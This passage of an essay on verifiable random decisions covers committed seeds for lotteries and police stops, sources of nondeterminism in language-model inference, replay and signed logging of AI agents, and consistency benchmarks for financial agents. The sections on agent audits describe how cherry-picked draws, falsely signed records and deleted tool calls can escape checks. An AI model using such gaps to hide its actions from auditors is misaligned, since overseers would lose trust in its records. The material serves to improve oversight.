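The company could also cheat before it commits. If it wants a schedule that comes up one time in 1,000, it can try about 1,000 seeds, which takes a computer less than a second, and commit to one that works. To rule this out, it can mix its seed with a number that nobody controls and appears only after the commitment, such as the result of a public lottery. Fare dodgers will see that number too, but they can't work out the schedule without the seed.

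Someone who can discard draws can rig the result without choosing the seed. An official who wants a result with a probability of 10 percent, and who can make ten draws and report only one, has a 65 percent chance of getting it, and the reported draw will look like an honest one. Each draw therefore needs a label that the official can't change, such as a date or case number, and refusing to reveal a seed must count as a violation. The Los Angeles officers who can request a new schedule from their program would need to log every request.

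A seed determines the action only together with the inputs. If a lottery's seed selects the 1st, 14th and 52nd names on a list, an official who knows the seed can make a friend win by reordering the list. The organisers must therefore commit to the list and the program before anyone can know the seed.

A program may be wrong even if its operator committed to it in advance. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its Diversity Visa Lottery after about 22,000 people had learned they had won. A programming error had picked about 90 percent of the winners from people who applied in the first two days of a month-long window. A commitment to that program would have proved only that the department ran it as written, so someone would still have had to check that it gave every applicant the same chance.

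### Officers who choose whom to stop

American law has been suspicious of "random" police stops because they let the officer choose whom to stop, a problem that a verifiable draw could partly address. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman had stopped a car to check the driver's licence and registration, and found marijuana. He had seen no violation and was following no guidelines. The US Supreme Court ruled that police may not stop individual drivers for such checks without specific grounds for suspicion. It objected to officers' "standardless and unconstrained discretion", and said states could use methods that left less to the officer, such as questioning everyone at a roadblock. In 1990 it upheld sobriety checkpoints at which officers stopped every car.

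The patrolman's choice was random only in the everyday sense that he gave no reason for it. He used no chance device, and such a choice can easily hide prejudice. A committed draw would take the choice away from the officer and leave evidence that he had not made it.

Justice Harry Blackmun suggested in a separate opinion that police might stop every tenth car. Like a random draw, this would remove the officer's discretion, but a smuggler could count cars and choose a safe place in the queue. A draw would be harder to exploit. Even an honest draw would leave open the policy question of whether police may stop drivers without suspicion at all.

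### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

A supervisor with the inspector's seed can reproduce every draw. This is harder with language models because their responses can vary even at temperature 0, where there is no draw. Larsen's tests showed this variation.

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230 and then another 4, it rounds back to 1,230 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order can change from one request to the next.

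In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why a model can give different outputs for the same input. The number of requests that the server processes together depends on how many other people are using the service, and it affects how the software splits up the additions. This can slightly change the results, and if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. A common theory attributed the variation to the many parts of a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, but the chip gives identical results if it repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times.

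Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab made the software add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was handling, all 1,000 responses were identical.

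The fix makes models slower. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a reduction in the average slowdown from about 62 to 34 percent in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so an operator can let the model choose words at random and still reproduce its response later.

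Users of hosted models usually have no such control. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also affect the output, and that small differences early in a long chain of reasoning can change the final answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described the problem in November 2026. This kind of variation is a poor substitute for a deliberate random draw, because nobody has set its probabilities and there is no seed to check.

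### Re-running a model and replaying its record

Besides generating text, an AI agent searches the web, queries databases and runs programs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that reusing a random seed can reproduce a model's word choices if the model, its input and the software stay the same, but web pages can still change and connections can still time out. An auditor who re-runs an agent a month later may therefore see it respond to different information than it had the first time.

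The alternative is to store every response from the model and its tools, and reuse them during a replay. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that files each response under a fingerprint of the full request, then looks it up during a replay instead of calling the model. In strict mode, the system also re-runs the ordinary code around the model and stops at the first event that differs from the log. This will expose, for example, code that read the clock without recording the time. Nakajima notes that only the log is reproducible, and that running the agent again could produce something else.

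Stored responses show what the agent did, but not whether the draw was fair, because a response an operator picked from ten attempts looks the same in the log as a first attempt. They are also weak evidence of what the agent would do next time.

The tools for replay are still immature. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that seals an agent's records with a digital signature and a timestamp. The system detected all three kinds of tampering tested. Replays made no new model calls in any of the ten scenarios, but only two ran to completion because the system could not yet use the tools' stored responses. Better software won't prevent whoever holds the signing key from signing a false record, and no later check will detect it.

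In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) store the seeds and outside inputs along with the agent's actions. Their guarantee depends partly on three conditions that cryptography cannot enforce. Each step must declare everything it depends on, every action with a lasting effect must enter the log, and the log's clock must never run backwards. To keep actions from going unlogged, they give only one component the passwords needed to change anything, so the agent cannot bypass it.

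Re-running a decision is more useful for judging the agent's probabilities. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the agent to the exact situation it faced at one step, lets it choose again many times, and reports how often each outcome follows. Suppose a customer-service agent wrongly paid a refund. If it pays again in 95 of 100 re-runs from the step where it decided, the policy is at fault. If it pays in only 2, the refund was an unlikely draw, though a 2 percent rate of wrong refunds may still be unacceptable. The auditor must still be able to run the model, and the tools must not issue real refunds during the re-runs.

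### How often financial agents repeat themselves

Financial firms have a practical reason to care about this. According to Rhodes and Kang, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, first set out considerations for supervising AI agents and keeping records of them in a December 2025 report.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how consistent such agents are. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented cases three times. Half the cases were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. The score for each case is the share of the three runs that match the most common version, so it can't fall below 33 percent.

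| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Same tools in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Same tools, order and inputs | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The agents usually reached the same decision, but often by different routes. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always passed the problem to a person. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes slightly differently and found nothing, while the searches in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. Some differences in the table are only in wording, which the strictest comparison also counts.

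Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 earlier runs and reported how often every run of a case agreed. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26 percent. Such results depend on the number of runs, so an agent can look more consistent simply because the auditor ran each case fewer times. For example, if an agent gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another the remaining 10 percent, three runs will all agree in 73 percent of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only 43 percent.

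High agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that the record is complete or that the decision is correct. In *DFAH-Bench*, two small models did simple accounting checks, and every repeat matched. The agreement score stayed perfect when the first tool call, or every tool call, was deleted from all 48 records. Comparing the records with a second log, written as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

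In the same work, one program that decides whether a banking agent may take an action repeated its verdict 98.7 percent of the time but matched the written rules only 54.5 percent of the time. A second program repeated its verdict 93.1 percent of the time and matched the rules 82.6 percent of the time.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest worrying less about whether runs are identical and more about which differences reach the official record. For example, a programming agent could take any route in a separate workspace, but its code would enter the product only if it passed a check fixed in advance, such as a set of tests or a person's approval. This works only if the agent can't do anything irreversible, such as sending a payment, before the check.

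### The person who loses the draw

Even if the record is complete, the draw was honest and the probabilities were reasonable, a person harmed by the draw can still object that someone in the same position was treated better. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail for a pickpocket. People could think this was wrong even if they believed the toss was fair, and the state later barred Friess from serving as a judge.

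Philosophers who defend lotteries have several replies. John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If five people have equal claims to one kidney, only one claim can be satisfied, but a lottery gives everyone an equal chance as a partial substitute. Peter Stone argued in a 2011 book that a lottery keeps out bad reasons, such as bribery or prejudice. It also keeps out good reasons, so he recommends it only when those have failed to separate the candidates.

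The law punishes a murderer more severely than someone who tried to kill and missed, although luck may be the only difference between them. In 1989, David Lewis compared this to a lottery in which equally guilty people run the same risk of the heavier penalty. In that sense the law treats them alike, though Lewis did not claim to have shown that such a system is just.

These replies work best when a benefit or burden can't be shared. Police can't search every car at an airport, and most drivers have equal claims to be left alone, so a random draw is a reasonable way to decide whom to delay. Broome's argument supports a language model much less when it helps one user and refuses another who typed the same request. The operator could give both users the same response, and a chance of getting the right response is worth less than getting it. Judge Friess could likewise have given every similar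 pickpocket 25 days.

Someone who loses a random draw also gets no reason they can dispute, because nothing about them explains the result. A driver picked under a rule can argue that the rule is unfair or that the police misapplied it. With a draw, the driver can check that the day's number was 0.83 and can challenge the probabilities.

Police can reduce this problem by choosing a place at random instead of a person. If a random draw selects one road each night and officers stop every car there, all drivers on that road are treated the same, and the officers have no choice to abuse. Drivers on other roads still avoid the delay by luck, but over many nights the delays will be spread among the users of all the roads.
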